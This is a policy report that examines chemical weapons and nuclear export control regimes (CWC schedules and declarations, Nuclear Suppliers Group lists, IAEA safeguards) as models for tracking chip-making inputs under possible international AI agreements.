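# Chemical and Nuclear Declaration Regimes as Models for Tracking Chip-Making Inputs

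## Why look to chemical and nuclear controls when tracking chip inputs?

Chemical and nuclear declaration regimes are international arrangements for monitoring the materials and equipment used to make weapons. Between them, they have states report specified chemicals, nuclear materials and equipment to an international body, license exports of them, and admit inspectors to check the reports. The best known are the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons; the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments; and the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Researchers drafting possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed borrowing from these arrangements to track chip inputs, meaning the materials, consumables, equipment and spare parts needed to make chips.

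Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inspectors can count these chips, and very few firms can make the best ones, so many proposals for restraining AI would limit or monitor chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts forward a draft treaty that would gather most AI chips into monitored data centres and track each new one from the factory to its installation.

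### The undeclared fab

Such a count is only as good as its coverage of new chips. A state could comply at every known site and still run a secret chip factory, or "fab". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes this undeclared fab from two kinds of cheating at declared fabs: under-reporting what the machines produce, and installing extra, unreported machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests inspecting known fabs to establish how many chips they make and of what kind. These inspections can deal with cheating at declared sites, but not with a fab that inspectors don't know about.

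For that case, Baker proposes using satellites and other remote sensing to spot construction, monitoring the sales of firms that supply fabs, and inspecting suspicious sites. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to monitoring construction, but expect controlling equipment and materials to need significant further effort. Still, an image of a large industrial building may not show what is inside, and tracking purchases can help determine that. A new fab needs machines and then a supply of chemicals, and unless the state makes all of these itself, it has to buy some of them from abroad.

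Most writers think an undeclared fab for advanced chips is unlikely today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider one infeasible because of the size and complexity required, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that covertly building a whole chip supply chain would be very difficult. Barnett expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. These are inferences from the structure of the market, based largely on its small number of suppliers, since nobody has yet had to search for a hidden fab under an AI agreement. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors.

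Two developments would weaken that reasoning. If dangerous AI needs less computing power in future, a smaller and cruder fab could make enough chips to break an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs would then become feasible, though they expect hidden data centres to become the harder problem sooner, and they recommend tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. The market could also become less concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Yoon et al. (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cite sharply different assessments of its progress, from "generations behind" in EUV lithography to domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. A country that already has engineers, toolmakers and declared fabs is far better placed to build a hidden fab than one starting from nothing, and is also more likely to be party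 to an AI agreement.

### How a chip is made, and from what

The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides chip production into design, wafer fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Design needs mostly software and licensed blueprints, and the physical inputs are used in the two later stages.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. The fab builds a circuit on it in layers, repeating roughly the same cycle for each one. Machines polish the surface, deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, project a pattern onto the coating (lithography), etch the pattern into the film, implant charged atoms to change how the material conducts, and strip off the remaining resist. The finished wafer is then cut into individual chips. In an AI chip, packaging joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory,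 stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. That memory needs its own fabrication lines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.

The table lists the main inputs at each step. It combines the OECD account with a register of critical items that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed for international monitoring.

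| Step | Equipment | Materials and consumables |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the wafer | Polishing and cleaning machines | Blank wafers, polishing slurries, cleaning chemicals |
| Lithography | EUV and other lithography machines, with their lenses and lasers | Photoresists; photomasks, which carry the pattern; pellicles, the films that protect masks |
| Deposition and etching | Deposition, etching, ion-implantation and annealing machines | Pure gases such as tungsten hexafluoride and disilane; quartz and silicon carbide parts for process chambers |
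| Packaging with high-bandwidth memory | Cutting and bonding machines | Memory stacks, packaging substrates, bonding wires |

Chip-making machines and materials pose different tracking problems. Only one company makes EUV machines, and their sales are rare and conspicuous. A fab that makes AI chips buys gases and resists for as long as it runs, which leaves a longer record of purchases, but ordinary chip factories buy many of the same materials. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

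Chemical controls have dealt with something like the consumables problem for decades. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical used to make it, but manufacturers also put it in water-based inks and dyes. Nuclear export controls are a more useful model for machines, because much of what they cover is specialised equipment and components. The nuclear comparison is limited, though, because enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Without such a trace, chip inspectors would have to rely more on records of who bought what.

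### The Convention, the Suppliers Group and the IAEA

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and binds more than 190 states. It has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). As the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains, the Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, with stricter verification for the more dangerous chemicals. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, and states have declared thousands of these sites.

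The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a much looser body. It grew out of meetings that the main exporting governments began after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a state could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It describes itself as "voluntary" and "non-legally binding". It works by consensus, has no formal secretariat or general budget, and does not rule on individual sales. Its guidelines have legal force only where a government has written them into national law. When a government refuses a sale of dual-use goods (items with both civilian and weapons uses), it notifies the other participants, which are supposed to consult it before approving such a sale themselves.

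The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out nuclear inspections. Its safeguards began in the 1950s as conditions of particular supply deals. They became compulsory for nearly all states after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, because the treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Iraq's clandestine weapons programme and cases in South Africa and North Korea later convinced governments that the agency needed better ways to find undeclared activities. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the agency wider information and access than ordinary safeguards.

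Safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols both bind a state once they are in force, but states can generally choose whether to join a Protocol. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had a Protocol. Most of the others accept inspection of everything they declare but have not accepted the Protocol's wider access. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 such states at the end of 2024. Even so, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

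The Suppliers Group has no formal link to the IAEA, but its main rule depends on the agency. Participants agree to sell items on the Trigger List, which covers goods specially designed for nuclear use, to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has placed all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. Designers of a chip regime could copy this arrangement, in which a voluntary group of sellers makes trade conditional on a binding inspection agreement.

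### One shipment, four tools

An end-use assurance, an export licence, a declaration and an inspection come from different parties at different times, though writers on export control often conflate them. To see how they fit together, suppose a company sells centrifuge parts to a civilian uranium enrichment plant in another country, and both countries follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and have Additional Protocols in force.

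Before parts for a nuclear plant are exported, the buyer's government gives the seller's government a written end-use assurance, promising that the parts will serve peaceful purposes and will not be passed to a third country without consent. The seller's government weighs this promise with whatever else it knows about the plant, then grants or refuses an export licence under its own law. After the parts have left, that government declares the export to the IAEA, which can ask the importing state to confirm it. Inspectors later visit the plant to compare its layout with the design the state reported, measure the nuclear material, and check seals and cameras for signs that anyone has touched the material since the last visit.

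Of these tools, only the licence can stop the sale in advance, and it depends on the judgement of a single government that may also want the export revenue. An assurance gives the seller grounds for complaint if the buyer breaks it, but does not show whether the buyer has done so. A declaration cannot stop the sale either, but it creates a record that an outside body can compare with other records. Baker argues that declarations help even when a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one.

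His example is Syria, whose atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can serve as radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a secret reactor. The mismatch in stated purposes strengthened an existing case, but it gave no warning while the building was under construction.

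Chip inputs are already subject to some of the controls used for chemical and nuclear goods. A lithography machine may need a national licence and an end-use statement from the buyer, but no international body receives a declaration of the sale or has a right to inspect the fab where the machine ends up.

### Three ways to supply a hidden fab

A state equipping an undeclared fab could try to hide the trade by misreporting it. It might import etching machines through a front company, label them as something else, or leave them out of its declaration. The natural remedy is to compare what the exporting and importing states each report about the same goods. This works only if the trading partner reports honestly and the records are accurate enough to distinguish deliberate omissions from clerical errors.

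The state could instead import everything openly and move it later. A declared fab orders photoresist for its declared production, both governments report the sale correctly, and the state then trucks some of the drums to the hidden site. Comparing the two governments' trade records won't reveal this domestic diversion, because both records are accurate. Detecting it requires comparing the fab's purchases with its output or counting the machines on its floor. Baker suggests both for chips, along with monitoring what enters and leaves the perimeter of a declared fab.

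A state could also make the inputs at home, so that nothing listed crosses a border. Iraq partly did this before 1991. Much of its clandestine effort went into buying dual-use goods that were not on any Nuclear Suppliers Group list and using them to build equipment that was. The group responded in 1992 by adding a dual-use list, which extended controls one step back along the supply chain. The equivalent for chips would be to track the lenses, lasers and chamber parts that go into lithography and etching machines, as well as the machines themselves. That would help only while the state's toolmakers still buy those parts abroad.

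## How do the Convention's schedules and declarations work?

Iraq's tactic of buying unlisted goods could work for chemical weapons too, since many are made from common industrial chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this by defining chemical weapons broadly enough to cover any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as one. Reporting and inspection apply to a much smaller group of chemicals, listed in the Convention's three schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* notes that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

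### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

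Chlorine shows how the criterion works. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists it among the choking agents, but it is in none of the schedules. Chlorine kept by a waterworks for disinfection is an ordinary industrial chemical, but an army that fills shells with it has still made chemical weapons and broken the treaty.

Inspectors cannot easily observe what a government intends to do with a precursor, but the reference to quantities lets them ask which peaceful activity would need, for example, 500 tonnes of it.

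The criterion closes a legal loophole but produces no information. For example, a plant that makes only chlorine files no declaration under the Convention. An AI agreement could similarly forbid supplying anything to an undeclared fab, but require reports only for a short list of chip inputs.

### What puts a chemical in each schedule

When states place a chemical in a schedule, they consider how useful it would be for weapons and how much of it peaceful industry needs. They must take into account the Convention's criteria for each schedule, but these criteria are not pass-or-fail tests.

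Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use. Some are listed because a state has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used them as weapons. Others qualify because they closely resemble a listed agent in structure, because they are toxic enough to be used as weapons, or because they are precursors used in the last stage of making an agent. Schedule 1 includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin, as well as chlorosarin, a precursor. Some Schedule 1 chemicals have small legitimate uses, such as saxitoxin, which laboratories use to calibrate tests for paralytic shellfish poisoning.

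Schedule 2 chemicals pose a "significant" risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. They include thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor found in inks and dyes, and dimethyl methylphosphonate, which is related to nerve agent precursors and is used as a flame retardant in textiles and foamed plastics.

Schedule 3 chemicals have also been used as weapons, or are important for making them, but industry may produce them in bulk. Triethanolamine is a precursor of nitrogen mustard and an ingredient in shampoos and household cleaners. Phosgene has been used as a weapon, but it is in the most lightly regulated schedule because plastics manufacturers depend on it.

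Several entries cover whole families of chemicals. One in Schedule 2 covers every chemical outside Schedule 1 that has a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms. The only exemption is the pesticide fonofos. A producer cannot escape such an entry by slightly altering a molecule, but a customs officer needs some chemistry or a good reference book to recognise which chemicals it covers.

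### Other chemical production facilities

The schedules leave out most of the chemical industry, including many plants that could switch to making a scheduled chemical. The Convention therefore has a separate category of "other chemical production facilities". In its guidance for companies facing inspection, the UK government (2016) explains that these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities".

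The category covers sites that synthesise more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", a term for nearly all carbon compounds. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making any one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements also found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

States declare where these sites are and roughly how much they make, but do not have to name each chemical, so they are reporting a production capability. The nearest equivalent in chip-making would be a fab that makes chips for cars or appliances, but whose owner could use the same machines to make AI chips.

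### The thresholds

The table gives the main thresholds from the Verification Annex, which sets the treaty's reporting and inspection rules. The full text is in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The inspections in the table are routine, but a state can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

| Category | Activity that counts | State declares the site above | Routine inspection above |
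|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount at the state's main small-scale facility or its one extra facility for protective work; 100 g a year at other facilities | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
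| Schedule 2: precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Production only | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other facilities: organic chemicals in total | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other facilities: one chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes a year at one plant | 200 tonnes a year at one plant |

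A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

For Schedule 2, the declaration threshold is a tenth of the inspection threshold, according to UK government guidance (2025). The OPCW therefore learns about many sites that are too small for it to inspect and can notice if one grows. A state must declare a Schedule 2 site if it crossed the declaration threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to do so in the next year, so a site can remain declared for some time after it falls below the threshold.

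The activities in the second column matter at least as much as the quantities. "Consumption" means turning a chemical into another through a reaction, and "processing" means a physical step such as blending or purifying. Both count for Schedule 2 but not for Schedule 3. A factory that consumes two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore be declared, while a shampoo maker that buys 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine does not have to be.

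Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check that nobody has diverted the chemical to a forbidden use. This is not a stated aim at Schedule 3 sites, where inspectors compare the plant's activities with its declaration and look in particular for Schedule 1 chemicals.

### What states declare, and when

A state declares individual sites and, separately, national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. It sends both to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff.

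| Declaration | Main contents | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | Amounts made, consumed, stored and shipped; recipients and purposes; precursors used | Past year by 31 March; plans for the next year by early October |
| Schedule 2 sites | Owner, address, activities and production capacity; amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported; purposes | Past year by 31 March; plans by about 1 November |
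| Schedule 3 sites | Owner, address and activities; production as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes; purposes | Past year by 31 March; plans by about 1 November |
| Other chemical production facilities | Owner, address and activities; approximate number of plants; production as a range | Yearly update by 31 March |
| National totals for Schedule 2 | Amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported; trade with each partner country | Past year by 31 March |
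| National totals for Schedule 3 | Amounts produced, imported and exported; trade with each partner country | Past year by 31 March |

Under the Annex, reports on the past year are due within 90 days after it ends. Plans for the coming year are due 90 days before it starts for Schedule 1 and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. A new member has 30 days to make its first declarations. If a Schedule 2 or 3 site adds declarable work that was not in its plan, the state must report it at least five days before the work starts.

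National totals do not include company names or individual shipments. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, the thresholds for trade totals are the same as those for sites, but apply to the country as a whole. A state that imports 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare the total and break it down by supplying country. If 25 tonnes came from one country, the importing state can enter that share as "<30 tonnes".

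Britain's national authority for the Convention deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 only nine of them submitted declarations of past activity for Schedule 2 sites, and none did for Schedule 3 sites. But 253 supplied data for the national totals, because Britain asks for information on these chemicals however small the amount. A government can therefore get most of its information about the trade from firms that have no declared sites.

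Many states miss the deadlines. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that, for activities in 2024, 69 states with something to declare reported on time and another 21 reported late. Belgium was one day late and Kuwait almost a year. Even under the deadline, a state that imports a chemical in early January has until the end of March the following year to report it, nearly 15 months later. A delay that long could help a state equip a fab before others found out.

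Other states can ask the Secretariat for a list of declared Schedule 2 and 3 sites and the chemicals they handle. The list does not include the sites' current quantities, which companies may regard as commercial secrets. Chip manufacturers would probably want similar protection.

### Mixtures

Many scheduled chemicals are shipped in mixtures, and states have agreed concentration limits below which they need not declare them. The limit is 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors, and 1% for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2. For those toxic chemicals, a state also need not declare production, processing or consumption at concentrations between 1% and 10% if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. Imports and exports at those concentrations still count towards the national totals.

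If a mixture is above the concentration limit, a state counts only the scheduled chemical in it. In the OPCW handbook's example, a plant consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of a Schedule 2 precursor, and its government declares 7.8 tonnes.

These limits exist because the Convention calls for declarations of weak mixtures only where the chemical is easy enough to recover, and the total weight large enough, to pose a risk. But a fixed percentage takes no account of total weight, so a thousand tonnes of a 30% thiodiglycol mixture need not be declared, even though it contains 300 tonnes of the precursor. A rule for chip inputs would face the same difficulty with diluted gases and ready-mixed process chemicals.

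### Trade in scheduled chemicals

A state may export Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party to the Convention, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. The one standing exception to the notice period is for transfers of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, which governments can report at the time of transfer. Each transfer appears again in the annual declarations, with its quantity, recipient and purpose. Tracking transfers this closely is feasible because the trade is tiny. Britain, for instance, had one in 2025.

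Since 29 April 2000, the Convention has banned parties from exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or importing them from non-parties. The ban exempts packaged consumer goods and mixtures with low concentrations of these chemicals. For precursors, the concentration limit is 10%, stricter than the 30% limit for declarations. A company therefore may not sell a 20% thiodiglycol mixture to a non-party, but it could sell the same mixture to a party without the sale appearing in any declaration.

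Schedule 3 chemicals may go to non-parties if the exporting government first obtains an end-use certificate from the buyer's government. That government must certify that the chemical will serve only permitted purposes and that nobody will re-export it. The certificate also lists the types and quantities of chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. If the buyer is a trading firm, it must identify the customers who will use the chemical. Mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical and packaged consumer goods need no certificate.

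The exporting government keeps the certificate and does not have to send it to the OPCW. The recipient, as a non-party, makes no declaration, so the Secretariat has nothing from the buyer's side to compare with the exporter's figures. The exporting state is left to check whether the promise was kept, and it may have few ways to do so.

These rules now affect few countries, because the Convention has 193 parties (Rautenbach and Kumar, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Convention doesn't require advance notice or an end-use certificate for trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between parties, although a government may require a licence under its own law. The OPCW therefore sees only the annual figures for most trade in scheduled chemicals.

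### A worked example: thiodiglycol

Suppose a plant makes a resin for inks by reacting thiodiglycol with other chemicals. It expects to consume 36 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026 and orders 40 tonnes of it, in pure form, from a producer abroad. Both countries are parties to the Convention.

In autumn 2025 the plant tells its government how much it expects to consume. By 1 November the government declares the site to the OPCW, giving its owner, address and activities, the planned consumption of 36 tonnes, and when the plant will use them, preferably specified to within three months. The Convention does not require governments to declare planned imports, so the declaration omits the 40-tonne order. The exporting government declares the producer's planned output by the same date.

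The shipment leaves in June 2026. Neither government has to tell the OPCW about it at the time. If the plant decides in August to consume 39 tonnes, its government must report the increase at least five days before the extra work begins.

After the year ends, the plant reports to its government that it imported 40 tonnes and, as originally planned, consumed 36. By 31 March 2027, the government declares these figures and the type of product the plant made. It also adds the 40 tonnes to its national import total and lists the exporting country as their source. By the same date, the exporting government declares how much the producer made and exported, and to which countries. Its national totals include the 40 tonnes sent to the importing country, which the Secretariat can compare with the importing country's figure.

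Four tonnes remain unexplained. They may be in the plant's warehouse, but the Convention does not require states to declare stocks of Schedule 2 chemicals, although it does for Schedule 1. The trade figures match perfectly and cannot show where the four tonnes went, but an inspection might. Because the plant consumes more than 10 tonnes a year, the OPCW must visit within a year of the first declaration, and inspectors can examine its records for signs of diversion. After that, they can return with 48 hours' notice, but no more than twice in a calendar year under the routine rules.

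Suppose instead that 40 small workshops each consume 0.9 tonnes. Together they use the same 36 tonnes, but none reaches the one-tonne threshold, so the government declares no sites and routine inspectors have none to visit. The imports still appear in the national totals if the government collects the data honestly, because the threshold for reporting them applies to the whole country.

An ink maker that blends thiodiglycol into its product would be processing it rather than consuming it, and would face the same thresholds. A firm that only imports, exports or repackages the chemical does not need a site declaration, and its trade appears only in the national totals.

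### Changing a schedule: the Novichok agents

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. In 2018, attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. The schedules did not list Novichok agents at the time. The general purpose criterion already banned using them as weapons, but states did not have to declare making or transferring them as scheduled chemicals.

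An ordinary amendment to the Convention needs a special conference at which no state votes against it, followed by ratification by every state that voted in favour. The schedules are easier to change. Any party can propose a change to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, where all members are represented. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and it binds every party without ratification.

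In 2019, the Conference approved the addition of Novichok agents and a family of carbamates, which are not Novichok agents, to Schedule 1. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020 and cover three families of chemicals, including the carbamates, and one compound. These were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention entered into force in 1997.

Even if no state objects, the time limits for recommending a change, objecting to it and bringing it into force add up to about a year. That may be tolerable for chemical weapons, where new agents are rare. Chip-making processes change faster, and a list of inputs that went 22 years without revision would be useless. Designers of a chip regime could borrow the rule that a recommended change is approved if no state objects, but they would probably want shorter deadlines and regular reviews.

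### A chip chemical already on the list

Phosphorus oxychloride is a Schedule 3 precursor that chip-makers use to dope silicon, which means adding small amounts of another element to change how the silicon conducts electricity. MEMS Exchange's *Phosphorus diffusion (POCl3)*, an entry in a catalogue of fabrication processes, describes heating wafers with the chemical at 900 to 1,100°C for half an hour to three hours. Phosphorus from the vapour spreads into the silicon. PCC's *Phosphorus oxychloride SOLAR GRADE (POCl3 SOLAR GRADE)* describes a high-purity grade that the manufacturer markets for semiconductors and solar cells.

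The Convention already requires states to declare at least one chip input, phosphorus oxychloride, but those declarations reveal very little about fabs. States declare sites that produce more than 30 tonnes of the chemical a year, not sites that consume it, so a fab could buy it for years without being declared. The fab's purchases might be included in national import totals, but only if the country imported more than 30 tonnes in a year, and those totals would also include supplies for solar cells and every other use. Advanced fabs may also need little of it, since they can dope silicon with ion-implantation machines instead.

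Declarations reveal even less about other inputs. The deposition gases tungsten hexafluoride and disilane are not in the schedules, and the rules for organic chemicals do not cover them because they contain no carbon. A factory that synthesises photoresist ingredients might qualify as an "other chemical production facility", but its declaration would not have to name those ingredients.

Moving an input from Schedule 3 rules to Schedule 2 rules would let an inspectorate look for missing material. With national figures for consumption as well as production and trade, it could add up what a country made and imported, subtract what it exported and what its declared fabs consumed, and ask where the rest had gone. Unreported stocks and weak mixtures would make the result less exact. The inspectorate could not do this calculation under Schedule 3 rules, because no state has to report how much its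 factories consume.

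## How do the nuclear lists and end-use assurances work?

Governments can usually tell from a chemical's formula whether it is in the Convention's schedules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a harder job because most of what it lists is equipment, and a pump in an enrichment plant can look much like one in a chemical plant. The group therefore defines items on its Trigger List by what the manufacturer designed them for, and items on its dual-use list mostly by how well they perform. The guidelines for the Trigger List are known as Part 1, and those for the dual-use list as Part 2.

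### The Trigger List

The Trigger List gets its name because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. It covers uranium, thorium and plutonium; reactors and some of the materials used in them; and plants that make or reprocess fuel, enrich or convert uranium, or produce heavy water, together with the equipment for each.

Equipment belongs on the list if it is "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233). The phrase comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its parties from supplying such equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material the equipment handles. The Zangger Committee, a separate body of 39 governments, interprets the phrase and keeps a similar list, according to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers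 Group (2026).

The test is what an item was designed for, not what it can do. The list covers a pump designed to circulate reactor coolant but not a general-purpose pump, even if a skilled engineer could adapt it. Explanatory notes help governments apply this test. For example, the note on coolant pumps mentions those certified to an American engineering standard for nuclear components, and the note on heat exchangers excludes those in emergency cooling systems.

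Graphite is harder to classify because a block of it has no design to examine. The entry sets a minimum purity and density and applies above 1 kg, but only to graphite for use in a reactor. The exporting government has to decide whether an order qualifies. The Group calls the Trigger List "illustrative" in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulated on its behalf. Two governments can therefore read the same entry differently.

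A similar test would work well for EUV lithography machines, which have no use outside chip-making, but badly for equipment designed to make both AI chips and car chips.

### The conditions of supply

The Part 1 guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), set conditions for selling Trigger List items to states without nuclear weapons. The buyer's government must give a written assurance that explicitly rules out any use leading to a nuclear explosive, even if the company buying the goods has already promised this.

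The second condition, the Group's main rule, is that IAEA safeguards cover all the receiving state's nuclear activities. New contracts are exempt only in rare cases where the sale is essential to the safe operation of an existing facility. The recipient must promise that, if its safeguards agreement ends, it will accept a new one covering the supplied items and anything produced with them. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out their own checks, and a recipient that refuses them should let the supplier take the items back.

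The third condition is physical protection against theft and unauthorised use. The receiving government is responsible for providing this protection at a level that follows IAEA recommendations and is agreed with the supplier. The two sides must also agree on who is responsible for the goods in transit.

The last condition covers retransfer, meaning passing the goods on to another country. The first recipient promises that any later recipient will give the same assurances. The promise also covers Trigger List items that the first recipient makes with the supplied equipment, so it cannot avoid the promise by copying a machine. For the most sensitive goods, including enrichment equipment and weapons-usable material, the original supplier must also consent to the retransfer.

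Even when a buyer meets all these conditions, a government should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Group adopted this "non-proliferation principle" in 1994. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from a research centre in Vienna, describes it as a positive obligation to examine each transfer thoroughly, since a state can belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still break it, as Iraq did.

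According to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, some assurances arrive within weeks, and few take more than a year. The guidelines set no deadline. Governments outside the Group tend to be slower because fewer of their officials know the procedure.

If the IAEA reports that a recipient has seriously breached its safeguards agreement, suppliers should consider suspending Trigger List exports while the agency investigates. If the IAEA's Board of Governors then finds the state in non-compliance, the Group should hold an extraordinary meeting within a month. Even then, each government decides for itself whether to stop selling, unless the UN Security Council orders it to.

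The rule on returning goods could be useful for chip-making machines. A supplier can identify a lithography machine by its serial number and could demand it back if a state expelled inspectors, although that demand might be hard to enforce. The supplier could not recover photoresist that a fab had already used.

### The dual-use list

Before adding an item to the dual-use list, participants consider whether weapons programmes have sought it, whether controlling it would be feasible and useful, how many suppliers there are, and how much of it ordinary industry uses.

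Because these goods have civilian uses, most entries on the list set technical cut-offs rather than relying on what the goods were designed for. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers maraging steel, a very strong alloy suitable for centrifuges, only if it can reach a tensile strength of at least 1,950 megapascals. It covers many lathes if they can position a tool to within 6 micrometres. An exporter can usually check such figures against the manufacturer's specifications.

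A buyer can avoid a cut-off by ordering something just below it. The list addresses one version of this problem, in which a manufacturer limits a device's performance with software and the buyer later removes the limit. For frequency changers, which can control the speed of centrifuge motors, it covers software and encryption keys that raise an unlisted device to the listed performance. The list also applies to second-hand goods. The same rule would matter in a list of chip-making machines, since fabs resell old ones.

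Controlled parts can also be exported inside other equipment. Under the list's general notes, a larger machine needs a licence if a controlled component is its "principal element" and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Governments decide whether a component is the principal element by its quantity, value and technical content. A machine that consists mostly of a listed laser would probably need a licence, but an etching machine worth millions of dollars would not need one just because it contains a few listed pressure gauges.

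### Licensing a dual-use export

Dual-use exports don't require full safeguards in the receiving country, but governments should refuse a sale if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to nuclear explosives, unsafeguarded nuclear facilities, or terrorism. Before approving a sale, the exporting government should obtain two documents: a statement from the end user saying what the goods are for and where they will be used, and an assurance that neither the goods nor any replica will go to nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work. Unlike the Part 1 guidelines, the Part 2 guidelines do not require this assurance to come from a government.

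The licensing official then compares these papers with other evidence. Under the guidelines, the official considers whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use makes sense for the buyer. For example, a university laboratory that orders a thousand corrosion-resistant gauges would fail this check without anyone having to prove that it lied. Other factors include the recipient state's safeguards record, the quality of its export controls, and any previous clandestine purchases, refused licences or diversions involving the buyer.

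If the destination country does not follow the guidelines, the exporter's government should also obtain a promise that nobody will re-export the goods, or replicas of them, without that government's consent. Between countries that do follow the guidelines, the seller relies on the buyer's country to control re-exports through its own licensing.

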